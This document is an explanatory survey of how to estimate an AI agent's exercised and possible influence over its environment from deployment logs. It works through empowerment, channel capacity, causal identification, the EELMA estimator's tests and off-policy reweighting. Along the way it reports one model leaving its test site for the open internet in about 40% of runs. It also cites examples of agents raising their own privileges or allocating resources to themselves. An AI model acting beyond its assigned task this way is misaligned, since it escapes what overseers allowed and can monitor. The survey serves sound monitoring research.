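# Estimating how much an agent could influence its environment from deployment logs alone

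## What it means to ask how much an agent could influence its environment

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking actions, observing the results and choosing further actions in response. Most of today's agents consist of a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The software around an agent usually records what the agent saw, what it did and what happened next. This record is called a deployment log, or log for short, and it comes from ordinary use rather than from experiments. A log shows at least part of what the agent changed in its surroundings. People responsible for an agent often also want to know how much it could change, and it is not obvious that a log contains the answer.

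Published work suggests four approaches: measuring only the influence the agent exercised, reweighting the log to represent behaviour the agent did not show, accepting a range of possible values, and running experiments. These approaches are reconstructions from research on other problems, such as judging medical treatments from patient records or giving robots a motive to act when they have no task. The researchers were mostly answering different questions rather than disagreeing with one another.

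### Agents, policies and logs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how programs learn to act from reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies it to language-model agents. At each moment the environment is in some state, which includes every file, mailbox and account that the agent might affect. The agent receives an observation of that state, usually as text, and takes an action, such as calling a tool. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. An outcome is any later feature of the environment that an investigator chooses to examine. It may be the whole next state or a single fact about it, such as whether a certain file still exists a week later.

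A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For Song and colleagues, a language-model agent's policy depends on both the model and the prompt, which may include standing instructions, memories and the model's own written reasoning. Changing the instructions therefore creates a new policy, even if the model is unchanged. The logging policy is the one that produced the log. The target policy is a different policy whose effects an investigator wants to estimate. The propensity of a logged action is the probability that the logging policy gave it. The horizon is the number of successive actions over which one measures influence.

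### Exercised and possible influence

Suppose an office agent has four tools, which rename a file, send a routine email, book a meeting room and delete the company's backups. Each tool always produces its own distinct outcome. Over a long log, the agent renamed a file in 98% of its decisions, sent the email in 1%, booked the room in 1% and never deleted the backups. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all the situations in the log as alike and these frequencies as the logging policy's exact probabilities.

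How strongly did the outcomes depend on what the agent did? Information theory has a measure for this, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, build up from the notion of entropy. The entropy of an outcome Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone has looked:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between an action A and an outcome Y is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the outcome:

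I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. In the office example it is zero because each tool has exactly one outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcomes, about 0.16 bits. This is the agent's exercised influence, the degree to which outcomes depended on its actions given how it actually behaved. The figure is low because a file got a new name 98 times in 100, so someone who always guessed that outcome would seldom learn anything from being told the agent's choice.

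For possible influence, one keeps the tools as they are and lets the action probabilities vary. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information between actions and outcomes that any choice of action probabilities can produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. If an agent has four tools and each leads to a different outcome, the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which the agent would attain by using each tool a quarter of the time.

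| Tool | Probability in the log | Bits contributed | Probability at capacity | Bits contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Send the email | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Book the room | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 2 |

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, draw the same distinction, calling the two kinds factual and potential influence. They imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer. Smoking's factual influence on cancer there is small, but its potential influence is very high. They think the setting determines which measure is preferable. A health service planning next year's hospital beds has reason to care about factual influence, while a tobacco regulator has reason to care about potential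 influence.

The capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states or observations is called empowerment. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) state that measuring this potential means disregarding what the agent actually does. They compare it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Song and colleagues instead define effective empowerment as the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's own policy, without maximisation, averaged over the states that the agent encounters. For a single decision of the office agent, empowerment is 2 bits and effective empowerment is 0.16 bits.

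Over a longer horizon, a sequence of actions replaces the single action. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. There are 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, but many of them end on the same square, so having many possible sequences doesn't guarantee much possible influence. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach in n actions, and it is lower in a dead end than at a crossing.

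### Three readings of "could"

The claim that an agent could delete the backups can mean at least three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes specific from general ability using the example of a trained tennis player. The player has the specific ability to serve when standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, but only the general ability when miles from any court with no racquet. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) treats statements such as "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" as similarly general, because they aren't tied to a particular moment. For a deployed agent, we also need to distinguish what it is able to do from what it tends to do, because it may have everything it needs to delete the backups and still have a settled habit of never doing so.

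Read most narrowly, the question asks what the same agent, with the same permissions, might do on another occasion. A log gives direct evidence about this if future occasions resemble past ones. If the agent has made ten thousand decisions without deleting a backup, that is good evidence that it rarely deletes backups, but weaker evidence that it never will.

In a wider sense, the question is what would happen if a different policy used the same tools. The policy could change because of new instructions, a model update, or a stranger who hides commands in an incoming email. The capacity measures possible influence in this wider sense. A log is only partly useful for estimating it, because the log contains no information about the effects of tools the agent never used. It does contain the effects of the tools the agent used, and under certain conditions those effects carry over to a policy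 that uses the same tools in different proportions.

The capacity is calculated by maximising over every conceivable policy, including policies that no existing model could carry out. This hardly matters over a single step, since any agent can call any of its four tools, but it may matter a great deal over fifty steps. The capacity then describes the tools and the surroundings more than the model. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses a notion closer to the system itself. It defines a system's contextual capabilities as the behaviours the system could exhibit right now, given the resources and opportunities currently open to it. It distinguishes these from the system's propensities, which are its general tendencies to show one behaviour and not another. "Propensity" also has a related but narrower meaning, the probability of a particular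 logged action.

On the widest reading, the agent also receives wider permissions. Sharkey and colleagues call the resources and opportunities open to a system its affordances, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives examples of what they make possible. A system with access to email can use its ability to write to people, and one with control over cloud accounts and credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Without that access, a system can't use these capabilities. The logs of an agent that had no email account contain no emails, so they can't show what effects its emails would have had.

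The second and third readings can overlap. Sharkey and colleagues add a class of reachable capabilities, which a system gains by using what it already has to obtain something more. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator. Similarly, an office agent with an email tool might ask an administrator for access to the payroll. If the horizon is long enough to include the request, the reply and what the agent does afterwards, influence over the payroll already falls under "a different policy using the same tools".

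### What to measure

Mutual information and capacity measure influence in bits. Two other kinds of measure appear in the literature, and they can give very different results for the same agent.

One meaning of influence is the change in an outcome relative to an inactive baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses such a baseline to define the disruption that agents should be discouraged from causing. It compares the state of the environment with the state the environment would have reached had the agent done nothing, where doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise the agent for changes that others made. In one of the paper's test environments, a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, a customer eats a dish that reaches the end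 of the belt, and an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state learns to take the dish away. Comparing with inaction from the outset removes that problem. Another option is to branch off just before the agent's latest action, which isolates the effect of that action. One must then follow both branches forward in time to capture delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent places it on a moving belt.

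Measuring influence in bits and measuring it against an inactive baseline give the most different results for an agent that deletes the backups at every decision. Its actions never vary, so the mutual information is zero, even though the company has lost all the backups it would still have if the agent had done nothing.

The other measure is the highest achievable chance of reaching a given state. Krakovna and colleagues call it reachability. In its simplest form the reachability of a state y from a state x is

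R(x; y) = max over π of P(the agent gets from x to y under policy π)

with a variant that gives less credit for arriving late. For the office agent, a state without backups has a reachability of 1, since one tool call is enough, although the agent never went there. Because the definition already contains a maximum over policies, reachability always concerns possible influence. The comparison with inaction is more flexible. One can apply it to the agent's actual behaviour or to any other.

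Unlike these two measures, a measure in bits does not require an investigator to name an outcome or a state worth tracking, which is its main attraction. Salge and colleagues wanted a quantity that did not refer to any task, and Song and colleagues recommend theirs for cases where nobody has written down goals or rewards. However, how much an outcome matters does not affect the calculation. Removing the deletion tool from the office agent lowers its capacity from 2 bits to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and removing the renaming tool instead lowers it by the same amount. Similarly, if a fault swapped the effects of the commands for renaming a file and deleting the backups, the exercised influence would still be 0.16 bits, but the backups would disappear in 98% of decisions.

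Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove theorems that make this worry precise for people who work with an AI assistant. They compare empowerment with a measure of attainment, built from the probability that a person would reach each of a set of goals if they pursued it. They prove that an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment can prefer an interface with enormous capacity over things irrelevant to the person's goals to one through which the person could attain every goal. They also show that rewiring an interface so that each goal produces the wrong result need not change how much the person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In simulations of randomly generated one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about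 half the time. Anyone who reports an agent's influence in bits should therefore also report which outcomes the measure covers.

### Seeing an action and setting it

Influence is a causal notion, whatever the unit. A log records what followed each action, which may differ from what the action caused. Suppose the situations in the office log now differ only in whether the order is late, and 2% of the decisions concern late orders. Customers complain the next day about roughly half of the late orders and 5% of the punctual ones, whether or not the agent sends the routine email. Because four-fifths of the agent's emails concern late orders, complaints in the log follow 41% of the emails and only 5.5% of the other decisions. If somebody made the agent send the email every time, complaints would follow 5.9% of the decisions, which is the overall rate in the log. An investigator who compared only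 the 41% and the 5.5% would wrongly conclude that the emails cause complaints.

The lateness of an order is a common cause here, since it affects both the agent's action and the outcome. To set an action from outside, whatever the agent would have chosen, is an intervention. In the notation that Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, use, P(Y | A = a) is the probability of an outcome after one sees action a, and P(Y | do(A = a)) its probability after one sets it. If Z stands for the common causes, then

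P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. The formula weights late and punctual orders by their share of all decisions, 2% and 98%, and that is how 41% shrinks to 5.9%. The correction works only if the log records which orders were late.

Capacity, too, is defined by what happens when actions are set. Salge and colleagues define empowerment using the probabilities that result from interventions. They allow observed data as a substitute, provided one can rule out any common cause of action and outcome and any influence of the outcome on the action. Klyubin and colleagues describe a direct method, which is to probe the environment with independent random actions. Observation alone can be enough, they note, in special cases such as a simulation where one sees the whole state of the system at every step, but no one sees the whole state of an office.

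*Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which force a variable to a single value, from soft ones, which replace the rule that governs it. Replacing the logging policy with a target policy is a soft intervention. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. It is usually used to predict future outcomes, such as whether new customers would complain less if the agent behaved differently. It is harder to estimate whether a particular customer would have complained last Tuesday if the agent had behaved differently, because one must also infer the unrecorded circumstances of that customer's case and hold them fixed.

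The standard view is that a log supports conclusions about setting actions when three conditions hold. Here Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if one set the action to a, S is the situation as the log records it, b is the logging policy, and π is the target policy.

- **Consistency:** if A = a, then Y = Y(a). The recorded action is the one that took effect, so the recorded outcome is the outcome of that action.
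- **No hidden common cause:** Y(a) ⊥ A | S for every action a. Among situations that look the same in the log, the agent's choice is statistically independent (the meaning of the sign ⊥) of what each action would lead to.
- **Overlap:** if π(a | s) > 0, then b(a | s) > 0. Every action that the target policy may take in a situation also had some chance of appearing in the log.

These conditions have different names in different fields. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls the absence of hidden common causes exchangeability and calls overlap positivity. Ge and colleagues use a stricter overlap condition, which requires every available action to have a probability above some fixed minimum. Their version of consistency also requires that an action in one case not affect the outcomes of other cases. For agents that take many steps, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)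 applies the conditions at each step and replaces the single situation with the complete history before the action.

In the office example, a policy that uses only the first three tools satisfies overlap, and any policy that might delete the backups violates it. The capacity of 2 bits was easy to work out only because we knew what the fourth tool does from the description of the tools, not from the log.

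## The view that logs should measure the influence an agent exercised

The influence an agent exercised is a property of the behaviour that produced the log. To measure it, an investigator can treat the logging policy as the target policy. Overlap then holds automatically, because every action the agent might take has some chance of appearing in the log. The office agent never deletes the backups, so the investigator doesn't need to work out what deleting them would do. A longer log also makes the estimate more precise.

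Measuring the influence an agent exercised also has practical advantages. Most evaluations of AI agents rely on benchmarks, sets of tasks with a definition of success for each. Song and colleagues object that people must design these tasks by hand, which takes considerable effort, and that an agent could become good at something outside the tasks without anyone noticing. A measure of influence in bits needs only recorded runs of an agent at work, with no tasks, rewards or experiments. Unlike channel capacity, it also describes the agent in use.

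The most developed proposal of this kind is EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), an algorithm that estimates effective empowerment from text. Song and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

### How effective empowerment works

Suppose that an agent takes action a in state s, and that the environment is in state s* some steps later. Effective empowerment compares two probabilities of s*:

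E = average of log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

The numerator is the probability of arriving at s* after taking action a in state s. The denominator is the probability of arriving there from s when the agent chooses its action as it usually does. If the action doesn't affect the future, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The average runs over the states the agent encounters, the actions it takes in them and the later states that follow. Song and colleagues' written formula also gives more weight to early decisions in a run, but their estimator takes a plain average.

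The number of steps between the action and s* is random, and each additional step makes a gap less likely by a factor of γ, the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, which Song and colleagues use in one calculation, the average gap is about ten steps. The investigator doesn't have to fix a single horizon, but choosing γ still means deciding how far ahead to look.

Only the action at the start of the gap counts as the input. The agent follows its usual policy from then until s*, so effective empowerment measures how much that one action affects what happens by s*. Empowerment in the maze instead takes a whole sequence of moves as its input.

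The same ratio gives a score for a single action in a single state if we average only over the later states. For the office agent, renaming a file scores log₂(1/0.98), about 0.03 bits, and sending the email scores log₂(1/0.01), about 6.6 bits. If the agent had deleted the backups once in ten thousand decisions, that deletion would have scored about 13.3 bits. These scores could help with monitoring because high scores mark moments when an agent departed from its habits in a way that made a difference. Like any measure in bits, they don't reflect how much an outcome matters, so booking a room also scores about 6.6 bits.

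Any of these numbers can be read as influence only if there is no hidden common cause. Song and colleagues assume that the recorded state is complete. This assumption can fail if the record omits the agent's goal, which shapes both its current action and its later ones.

### How EELMA estimates it

In a small game, one can estimate both probabilities by counting. Counting fails for most language-model agents because their observations are long texts that rarely repeat word for word. For example, a webpage with one changed line would count as a new state.

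EELMA first cuts the recorded runs into triples of a current state, the action taken there and a later state from the same run. A pretrained language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a small trainable network compresses the list to 32 numbers. Further networks then compute two scores for how well a later state fits what came before, one using the current state alone and the other using both the current state and the action.

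The networks learn to identify which later state actually followed a given current state. They receive the current state and a batch of candidate later states, 256 in the published configuration. Only one candidate is correct, and the others come from different runs. Training raises the score of the true candidate relative to the rest, first without the action and then with it. This method is called contrastive learning, and its training objective here is InfoNCE. If knowing the action makes the true future easier to identify, the action carried information about that future.

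Once training has converged, the two scores should approximate

score(s, a, s*) = log P(s* | s, a) − log P(s*) − log C₁

score(s, s*) = log P(s* | s) − log P(s*) − log C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are unknown. Subtracting the second score from the first removes P(s*) and leaves the logarithm of the ratio in the definition, apart from the unknown terms. EELMA's estimate is the average of this difference over the sampled triples. The computation is cheap compared with running the agents. For the largest experiment, on websites, Song and colleagues put it at about 5% of the cost of collecting the trajectories, and their estimates settled down once they had used roughly half of the data.

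The idea of estimating influence as a difference is older than EELMA. It relies on a standard identity, here in the notation of the office example with S for the current state and S* for the later one:

I(A; S* | S) = I(S, A; S*) − I(S; S*)

*CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) used this identity with trained classifiers instead of InfoNCE. It performed best of the methods compared and still worked on 100-dimensional data, whereas the most widely used earlier method gave no reasonable results beyond five dimensions.

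The weakness of the approach is that it can underestimate mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that the InfoNCE objective is always below the true mutual information when the number of candidates is finite. For a true value of 2 bits, it gives at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. It can never exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates.

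Lower bounds on two quantities do not give a bound on their difference. Suppose the state and action together provide 3.0 bits of information about the future and the state alone provides 2.8, so the action adds 0.2 bits. Estimates of 2.5 bits for the state and action and 2.6 for the state alone are both valid lower bounds, but their difference is −0.1. Estimates of 2.9 and 2.4 are also valid, and their difference is 0.5. True mutual information is never negative, but some of Song and colleagues' estimates are. They explain this by describing EELMA as approximating influence with a lower bound that happens to fall below zero. Because EELMA subtracts one learned quantity from another, even a positive estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

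The unknown terms C₁ and C₂ cause a separate problem. In a multiple-choice test, adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change which one scores highest, so training never determines that amount. Ryu and colleagues show that it can be different for every question, which for EELMA means for every combination of state and action. They conclude that one can't simply insert InfoNCE scores into the formula for mutual information. Song and colleagues treat the terms as constants and acknowledge that the subtraction leaves some bias. If the bias varies from action to action, two actions with equal influence can receive different estimates. To fix this, Ryu and colleagues propose adding questions where none of the candidates is the true one, but EELMA doesn't include them.

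How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from games small enough for counting.

### Tests in two games

One game, Gridworld, has a five-by-five board with four boxes. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, could move one square at a time or push a neighbouring box. Song and colleagues tried three layouts. In one, immovable boxes walled the agent in. In another, the boxes were also immovable but left a way out. In the third, the agent could push the surrounding boxes aside. In the other game, the Tower of Hanoi, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks have 81 possible arrangements, and the start and goal arrangements were random. The agents produced 800 trajectories in total.

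Song and colleagues compared EELMA's estimates with values they calculated by counting how often each action in each state led to each later state. The two sets of values correlated strongly across states. In Gridworld, the typical error was 0.056 bits, and the average influence calculated from the counts was 0.134 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, the figures were 0.158 and 0.295 bits. The errors are therefore about half as large as the average influence. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the agent has less influence when it can only move back and forth between two squares, but the errors are too large to take an individual value literally.

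The counts also came from the same trajectories that EELMA used, so the comparison shows that EELMA agrees with a simpler method. It can't reveal an error that both methods share, such as one due to a hidden common cause.

Song and colleagues then had a language model reword every observation, so that the same board position appeared in many different sentences. This is closer to what a deployment log looks like. The error from counting rose to 0.302 bits in Gridworld and 0.438 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's reported error stayed at 0.048 and 0.127 bits. The Gridworld result is convincing. For the Tower of Hanoi, however, an appendix gives EELMA's average after rewording as 0.025 bits, against 0.295 from counting on the original text. That gap of 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127 bits. Song and colleagues also write in the appendix that performance in this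 game "degrades substantially".

The choice of embedding model also affected the results. Across three models, the error in the reworded Gridworld ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits, and the smallest model did best. Leaving the embedding model unadapted roughly doubled the error in another comparison, and retraining all of it made training collapse. In the games, researchers can find the best configuration by checking results against counts, but an investigator who has only a deployment log can't do this.

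The most informative experiment for separating exercised from possible influence changed the agent but not the game. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving an agent a memory of its three previous steps raised the figure in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. The available moves and their effects did not change, so the channel capacity did not either. An investigator who took 0.01 bits as a measure of what an agent could do in Gridworld would have been wrong, since restoring the instruction gives a figure 19 times higher.

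### Tests on websites and in customer service

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran four models on four of its sites: a code repository (GitLab), a discussion forum (Reddit), an online shop and its administration pages. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives an agent credit for completing a task, but less credit the more steps it takes. The results for three of the models can be used to compare effective empowerment with plain success rates.

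| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11.1% success | 0.51 bits, 14.4% success | 0.38 bits, 12.2% success |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 4.7% success | 0.71 bits, 14.2% success | 0.39 bits, 17.1% success |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 15.5% success | 0.69 bits, 12.8% success | 0.55 bits, 15.0% success |
| Shopping administration | 0.36 bits, 9.3% success | 0.46 bits, 14.8% success | 0.36 bits, 17.0% success |

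Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward within GitLab, Reddit and Shopping administration, each based on only four models. In both GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more discounted reward than GPT-4o-mini but had lower effective empowerment, so much of the agreement comes from GPT-4o leading on both measures. The choice of discounted reward also matters. Across all four sites, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, yet GPT-4o had higher effective empowerment at every site and tended to need fewer steps.

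When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39, partly because the number of bits depends on the site. GPT-4o-mini earned about three times as much discounted reward in Shopping administration as on Reddit, but scored fewer bits. Bits are therefore a poor basis for comparing agents in different environments. Simpler measures computed from the same trajectories still did worse. The variety of states visited had a correlation of 0.16 with discounted reward, and the variety of actions 0.09.

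On the Shopping site there was no clear relation. Song and colleagues suggest that tasks such as finding the price range of a printer depend on reasoning about numbers, and that the agents could already navigate the site well enough. The lack of a relation counts against the measure only if the measure is meant to predict success. An agent that visits every page and then reports the wrong price has exercised just as much influence over its browser as one that reports the right price.

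The result for the fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, is similar. It did badly on the Reddit tasks, but its effective empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, about 40%, it left the test site for outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate, but they later also describe it as "genuine but task-irrelevant control". The second description seems right. For someone who worries about what an agent does outside its assigned task, a high score for an agent that went onto the open internet is a reason to trust the measure.

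The measure's failure on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, is harder to defend. Agents there respond to simulated customers by calling software functions. In the airline tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their performance. In the retail tasks the order was reversed. All three models passed only 3 to 7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid function calls, each of which produced its own error message. Because the messages depended on the calls, mutual information was high. A perfect estimator would have given the same ranking, since the mistake is counting error messages as outcomes. An investigator can avoid this mistake only by deciding which parts of the environment matter, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

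The login study is the most relevant to monitoring. Song and colleagues switched off the automatic login to the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find a username and password elsewhere and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. EELMA gave valid entries an average of 0.268 bits and invalid entries −0.094 bits, although nobody had labelled logging in as important. The difference was clear for passwords, where valid entries averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. For usernames it could have been due to chance, because GPT-4o typed only 22 invalid ones.

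These numbers depend on how often the agent failed. GPT-4o typed a wrong password slightly more often than a right one, 265 times against 244, so a right password changed what one would expect next. If a better agent typed the right password every time it reached the login page, its choice would not help predict what happened next, and the true score of the entry would be zero, even though the agent would have gained the same access. EELMA may therefore be better at detecting an agent's first or occasional successes than its established skills. Logging in was also part of the assigned task, so the study doesn't test whether EELMA would detect access that nobody intended.

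Song and colleagues generated all of these trajectories for their study, so none came from an agent in ordinary use, where tasks are more varied, users interfere and the record may be incomplete. The models are also old by now. The newest date from 2025, and none of the three in the table completed more than 18% of its tasks on any site. Agents that usually succeed may make fewer varied mistakes, and it is unclear whether their scores would still follow their performance. Nobody appears to have published a test of EELMA on newer agents, although suitable data exist. The corpus behind *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) contains 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, and the part selected for analysis covers 80 models. Because those trajectories also come from benchmarks, testing EELMA on them would address the age of the models but not the difference between tests and deployment.

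### What the scores imply about possible influence

Some of Song and colleagues' wording suggests that EELMA measures possible influence, though they don't claim that it does. In a summary for general readers, they describe empowerment as "how many different futures an agent can navigate toward". Their formula measures only how far the agent's choices separated the futures that its own behaviour led to. They are more accurate in the paper's discussion, where they write that the measure captures what an agent does to its environment. They add that it leaves out indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe or decide, and that a high score doesn't show that an agent is seeking power.

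They computed capacity for the two games with a standard algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities until mutual information stops rising, but they did not attempt this for the websites. For the Tower of Hanoi, they obtained the necessary transition probabilities by trying moves in the game itself. In both games, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum as they added boxes or disks. A score from a log therefore doesn't show how close an agent is to the maximum, and the gap may be largest in complicated environments.

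Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that effective empowerment indicates general ability. They adapt a proof from earlier work on assistants to derive a lower bound on an agent's average reward over many possible goals, and this bound rises with effective empowerment. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's own policy gives it some chance of reaching every state of the environment. The office agent violates this assumption because it never reaches a state without backups. The argument therefore doesn't cover agents whose policies never reach some states, and for them the only evidence is the correlations with reward.

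A high score implies that the agent's capacity is at least that high. Capacity is the maximum over a set of policies that includes the agent's actual behaviour, so exercised influence is a lower limit on it, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note in their own setting. This holds for the true value of exercised influence, but not necessarily for EELMA's estimate of it. A low score implies much less about capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person who pursues a goal so predictably that, once the goal is known, nothing is left to chance and their actions generate no information.

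*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) presents an older measure that makes the asymmetry precise. The measure is meant to detect when a robot arm can affect an object, which it can do only when the two are close enough to touch. It is the mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next position, given the current state. Unlike the measure used by Song and colleagues, it is calculated as if the arm chose its actions uniformly at random, which makes it a lower limit on empowerment over one step. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the method separated moments of influence from other moments with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

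Seitzer and colleagues also prove that if the object's next position depends on the action under any one policy, the agent has influence over the object in that state, and the same dependence exists under every policy that gives each action some chance. If no dependence appears, we can conclude that the agent has no influence only if the policy that produced the data gave every action some chance. Both results assume that the state is fully visible, so that nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome.

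Under that assumption, the office log is enough to show that the agent can influence file names. The log shows no connection between the agent's actions and the backups, but that is not evidence that the agent can't influence them, because the one action that would reveal the connection had no chance of occurring.

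## The view that reweighted logs can show what other behaviour would have caused

The office agent never deleted the backups, but it sent the routine email in 1% of its decisions. If nothing outside the log influenced when the agent sent it, those decisions form a small, unplanned experiment. An investigator can use them to estimate what would have happened if the agent had sent the email half the time, or every time.

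The methods come from off-policy evaluation. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, argue that off-policy evaluation and treatment effect estimation are two approaches to the same problem. Both estimate the results of choices that differ from the recorded ones. The investigator must first name a target policy and an outcome, so each estimate covers one alternative. Estimating channel capacity also requires finding the policy with the most influence.

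### Weighting the actions an agent rarely took

Suppose an agent answers each request in a company's shared workspace by either giving advice or running a script. The outcome Y is 1 if a file outside the agent's own folder changes within the next hour (an external change) and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 decisions, the agent gave advice 900 times, and 45 external changes followed. It ran a script 100 times, and 40 external changes followed. Some changes follow advice because people act on it or because a colleague happens to be editing a file. We again treat all situations as alike and take 0.9 and 0.1 as the exact propensities.

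The importance weight of a logged decision is the target policy's probability of the action divided by its propensity:

w = π(A | S) / b(A | S)

If the target policy is "always run a script", each script in the log has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each piece of advice has a weight of 0. The importance-weighted estimator is the average of the weighted outcomes:

V_weighted = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Yᵢ

The reweighted estimate is (40 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.40, so external changes would follow 40% of decisions if the agent always ran a script.

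To see why this works in general, write μ(s, a) for the average outcome of action a in situation s. In that situation, the expected value of a weighted outcome is

Σₐ b(a | s) × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × μ(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) μ(s, a)

Reweighting cancels the propensity, leaving the average outcome under the target policy. This requires overlap, because the propensity can't cancel for an action whose propensity is zero. To read the result causally, we must also assume that the action and the outcome have no hidden common causes.

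The same calculation for "always give advice" uses a weight of 1/0.9 and gives 0.05. The agent's influence, measured as a change in the outcome, is the difference between the two policies, 0.35. In the log, external changes followed 8.5% of decisions, 3.5 percentage points more than if the agent had always given advice. The agent could therefore have had ten times as much effect on this outcome as it did, using only actions already in its log.

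Because the situations in this example are all alike, dividing 40 by 100 would have given the same 0.40. Weighting is needed when situations differ, as they did with the late orders, where complaints followed 41% of the routine emails although the emails didn't cause them. In 10,000 of those decisions, the agent sent 80 emails about the 200 late orders, a propensity of 0.4, and 20 about the 9,800 punctual ones, a propensity of about 0.002. For a policy that always sends the email, each email about a late order has a weight of 2.5 and each one about a punctual order 490. Complaints followed 40 of the emails about late orders and one of the others. The estimated complaint rate is therefore (40 × 2.5 + 1 × 490) / 10,000, or 5.9%, which is the correct figure.

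The main weakness of weighting is that a single estimate can be far off, even though the estimator is correct on average. Here, one complaint accounts for 490 of the 590 weighted complaints. If customers complain about 5% of punctual orders, there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 customers complains, and the estimate would then be 1%. Two complaints would make it 10.8%.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the variance of the estimate generally grows with the square of the weights. A policy that resembles the logged behaviour is therefore much easier to evaluate. If the workspace agent ran scripts in 20% of decisions instead of 10%, the estimated rate of external changes would be 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.15. For "always run a script", the interval is wider, from 0.28 to 0.52. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure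 that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

### Combining weights with predictions

The direct estimator does without weights. An investigator fits an outcome model m(s, a), which predicts the average outcome of each action in each situation, and averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

V_direct = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Sᵢ) m(Sᵢ, a)

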